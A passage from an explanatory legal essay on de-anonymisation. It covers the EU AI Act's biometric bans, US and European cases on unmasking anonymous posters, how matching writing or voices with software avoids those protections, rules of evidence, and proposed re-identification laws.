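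Since February 2025 the act has banned police from using such systems in real time in publicly accessible places. National laws can allow exceptions for finding missing people and the victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. The ban covers only physical places open to the public, so it does not apply to social media, chat rooms or prisons. Police may search recordings afterwards, subject to additional safeguards.

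The act also bans using AI to build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. The Commission notes that this ban does not cover voice samples. A company could collect voices from millions of online videos without breaching the ban, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

The act classes most other uses of remote voice identification as "high-risk" and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them. At least two people will usually have to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. This could protect some people whom software wrongly matches, although two reviewers who see the same high score may make the same mistake.

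None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

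Software that compares writing styles is outside the biometric rules if the Commission is right about text. It could still be high-risk, for example if police use it to assess the reliability of evidence.

### Protection for anonymous speech

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the Ohio law as it applied to her, because the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous. The ruling limits what governments can require, but it gives authors no right to stop private individuals from recognising their writing.

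Someone who wants to sue an anonymous poster usually has to get a court to make the website or internet provider reveal the name. Many American courts follow one of two state decisions from the 2000s. In one, *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a company asked a New Jersey court for the identity of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The court required the company to try to notify the poster, specify the offending statements and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the poster's right to anonymity. The company did not get the name because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

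*Doe v. Cahill* (2005) concerned an anonymous blogger's insults about a town councilman in Delaware. The state's supreme court kept the requirements of notice and evidence but dropped the separate weighing of interests. It protected the blogger's anonymity because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts for statements of fact.

Plaintiffs can meet these tests. In 2017 a California appeals court ruled that the software company ZL Technologies had shown enough evidence of libel to make Glassdoor identify employees who had reviewed the company.

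Prosecutors have to meet a lower standard. Also in 2017, a federal appeals court upheld a grand jury subpoena ordering Glassdoor to identify the people who wrote eight reviews of a government contractor under investigation for fraud. The judges asked only whether the grand jury was acting in good faith.

The leading European case is *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v Austria (No. 3)* (2021). Readers posted harsh comments about politicians on the website of the newspaper *Der Standard*, and Austrian courts ordered its publisher to hand over the commenters' details. The European Court of Human Rights held that the order violated the publisher's freedom of expression because the Austrian courts had not weighed the competing interests. The Court also found that there is no absolute right to anonymity and that the commenters did not count as journalists' sources.

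Since 2025 the US government has tested how much protection anonymous critics have. The Department of Homeland Security can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) report that in September 2025 the department sent some to Meta to learn who ran Instagram accounts that had posted about immigration raids in California. When the subpoenas were challenged, the department withdrew them before a judge could rule. Steve Loney, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said that avoiding a ruling allowed the department to keep issuing subpoenas, and that the burden of going to court falls on the individual user.

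The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* cites a *New York Times* report that the Department of Homeland Security sent hundreds of such subpoenas to companies including Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta. One user's lawyer knew of only five recent court challenges to them.

Federal prosecutors have also used grand juries to seek the identities of anonymous users. In November 2026 four such users brought a class action over subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta, alleging that prosecutors are retaliating against people who criticise immigration enforcement, according to the ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). Sellers's *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics* (2026) reports that the ACLU has identified at least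 35 subpoenas from the same investigation. The ACLU also says that prosecutors want the information for ICE investigators, according to the Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). If the court applies the good-faith test from the Glassdoor case, the retaliation claim will probably be central, since an investigation meant to punish critics would fail that test.

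### How matching avoids the unmasking rules

Someone who can identify an author by matching may never have to deal with any of these protections. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The unmasking rules restrict people who use the law to obtain a name, such as a company suing a poster or a prosecutor with a subpoena.
2. The restrictions apply when that person asks a court, a platform or the speaker for the name.
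3. Someone who compares public text with known samples, or gives it to a chatbot, doesn't need to ask any of them.
4. Therefore, that person can learn the name without notifying the author, showing evidence of wrongdoing or persuading a judge that the name matters more than the author's anonymity.

Under *Cahill*, a court would refuse to order disclosure of the engineer's identity if her review contained only opinions, but her former employer could still compare the review with her emails. Similarly, a court victory for the four anonymous users would restrict subpoenas but would not stop an agency from analysing their public posts.

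The third premise is true only of some people, because someone who has published little gives a searcher little to compare. A match is also weaker evidence than a platform's records, which can show the email address behind an account. The argument therefore applies best to prolific writers and to searchers who already have a shortlist.

The first two premises are accurate for the American cases, but other laws apply to the matching itself. Under the GDPR, an employer that matches a review to a worker is processing personal data. It needs a legal basis, which would usually mean showing that its interests outweigh hers, and it generally has to tell her what it is doing. She can demand to see the result, and anyone wrongly matched can demand a correction.

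The GDPR's protection against matching voices and writing has limits. The law does not cover purely personal activities, which could include a private individual's search, and it allows exemptions for journalism. It is also hard to enforce against secret matching, because people are unlikely to complain about a comparison they have never heard of. The United States has no general federal equivalent. California's privacy law gives employees similar rights but largely exempts information that people have made public themselves.

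Laws against stalking and harassment cover private individuals as well as companies, but usually only once the searcher does something with the name. US federal stalking law requires a course of conduct and an intention to harm, harass or intimidate. Illinois has let victims of doxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them) sue since 2024, and the Netherlands made doxing a crime the same year. Laws like these could deter an abusive former partner from posting the address of a woman he has recognised from a forum, but they do nothing about an employer who quietly gives a bad reference.

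Some employment laws address that kind of retaliation. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people whose employers identify them after they report wrongdoing anonymously, and American labour law protects many employees who act together over pay and conditions. The engineer would have to prove why she got the bad reference, and a review that only calls her manager incompetent might not be protected.

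Governments face further limits. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the Moscow metro. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. The court held that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression, although the pictures were public and no platform had handed over his name. Similar reasoning could apply to a state that identifies dissidents by their writing, but the court emphasised how intrusive facial recognition is and might be more lenient about text.

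American constitutional law offers less protection, because people ordinarily can't expect privacy in what they post publicly. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies can keep of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. But it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement activity, and an agency that analyses its critics' posts would probably rely on that exception.

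### Compelled samples and evidence in court

In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed a grand jury investigating illegal gambling to order about 20 people to read a transcript aloud so that investigators could compare their voices with intercepted calls. The Court held that reading aloud was not testimony against oneself, since the grand jury wanted only the physical properties of the voices. It also found no unreasonable search, because people constantly expose their voices to others. On the same day, in *United States v. Mara*, the Court applied its reasoning about searches to handwriting samples.

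It is less clear whether the state could make someone write a few paragraphs in their own words so that software could analyse the style. Courts have disagreed even about spelling. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the way a suspect spells dictated words is an identifying characteristic, much like the way he crosses a "t". In 1984 another court suggested that spelling a dictated word also communicates how the writer believes it is spelled. Composing a paragraph communicates far more. Investigators rarely need to compel a writing sample, though, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination does not protect the contents of emails that a suspect wrote voluntarily.

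European law is stricter about how police obtain voice recordings. In *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001), suspects refused to give voice samples, so police secretly recorded them at the station. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the right against self-incrimination because it considered the recordings similar to blood or hair samples. But it found a violation of the right to privacy because no law regulated the secret recording.

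A court may reject a comparison even when a sample is available. American federal rules let a witness who knows a person's voice identify it on a recording. Expert evidence must pass a stricter test, in which judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether other specialists accept it. For decades, experts compared voices by looking at spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. California's supreme court rejected that evidence in *People v. Kelly* (1976) because the prosecution had not properly shown that scientists accepted the method. A federal judge in Texas excluded spectrogram evidence in 2003.

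Modern voice matchers have measurable error rates, which should help them pass this test, but a careful judge would want them tested on recordings like the one in the case.

Evidence about authorship has had mixed success in court. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge let an FBI analyst describe similarities between threatening letters and the defendant's known writing but did not let him conclude that the defendant had written them. Such a ruling leaves jurors to judge how strong the similarities are, though they are unlikely to know how many other people share them.

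These safeguards apply only in court. In the Unabomber case, investigators used a writing comparison to help get a search warrant, which requires much less proof than a conviction. An employer deciding whom to blame for an anonymous review doesn't have to follow any rules of evidence.

### Proposed reforms

In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public places by their faces, gait, voice, typing or other biometric signals. Lawmakers chose the AI Act's narrower ban, arguing that police sometimes need such systems to find abducted children or prevent attacks. Even the broader ban would probably not have covered matching ordinary text.

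In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing data protection so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would give companies more certainty, but it would also let an archive without a list of interviewees publish transcripts outside the GDPR, even though any reader with a search agent might identify some of the speakers. In February 2026 the data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings.

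In the United States, EFF called on technology companies in February 2026 to resist the Department of Homeland Security's administrative subpoenas, which EFF considers unlawful. If a company refuses, the department must either ask a judge to enforce the subpoena or give up. Refusing is riskier when the demand comes from a grand jury, because a court can punish a company that disobeys. Companies can only protect the names they hold, so refusing doesn't help users whom an agency can identify from their posts.

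In August 2025, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold AI output that a party submits without an expert to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. A prosecutor could not show jurors a chatbot's answer about who wrote a letter without first showing that it met this standard. Critics fear the rule would encourage parties to submit AI output without experts, whom the other side can question.

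A law against re-identification would come closest to closing the gap. In 2010 the privacy consultant Robert Gellman proposed that people who share de-identified data should be able to make recipients sign contracts, backed by legal penalties, not to identify anyone. Britain made it a crime in 2018 to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Security researchers objected that the law could punish people who test whether anonymisation works, and Parliament added a defence for them. The offence could apply to someone who names the nurse from her published transcript. It probably doesn't cover naming the engineer from her review, because she wrote it anonymously and no organisation de-identified it.

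In the same year as Gellman's proposal, the law professor Paul Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* that a ban on re-identification would fail, because people can do it in private and leave no trace. Chatbots weaken this objection slightly, since their providers may keep records of users' questions, but a searcher can avoid those records by running an open model at home.

In the EU, a ban on re-identification could also harm the interviewees it is meant to protect. The Court of Justice disregards means of identification that the law prohibits, so a ban could support an archive's claim that its transcripts are anonymous. Interviewees might then lose their GDPR rights over those transcripts.
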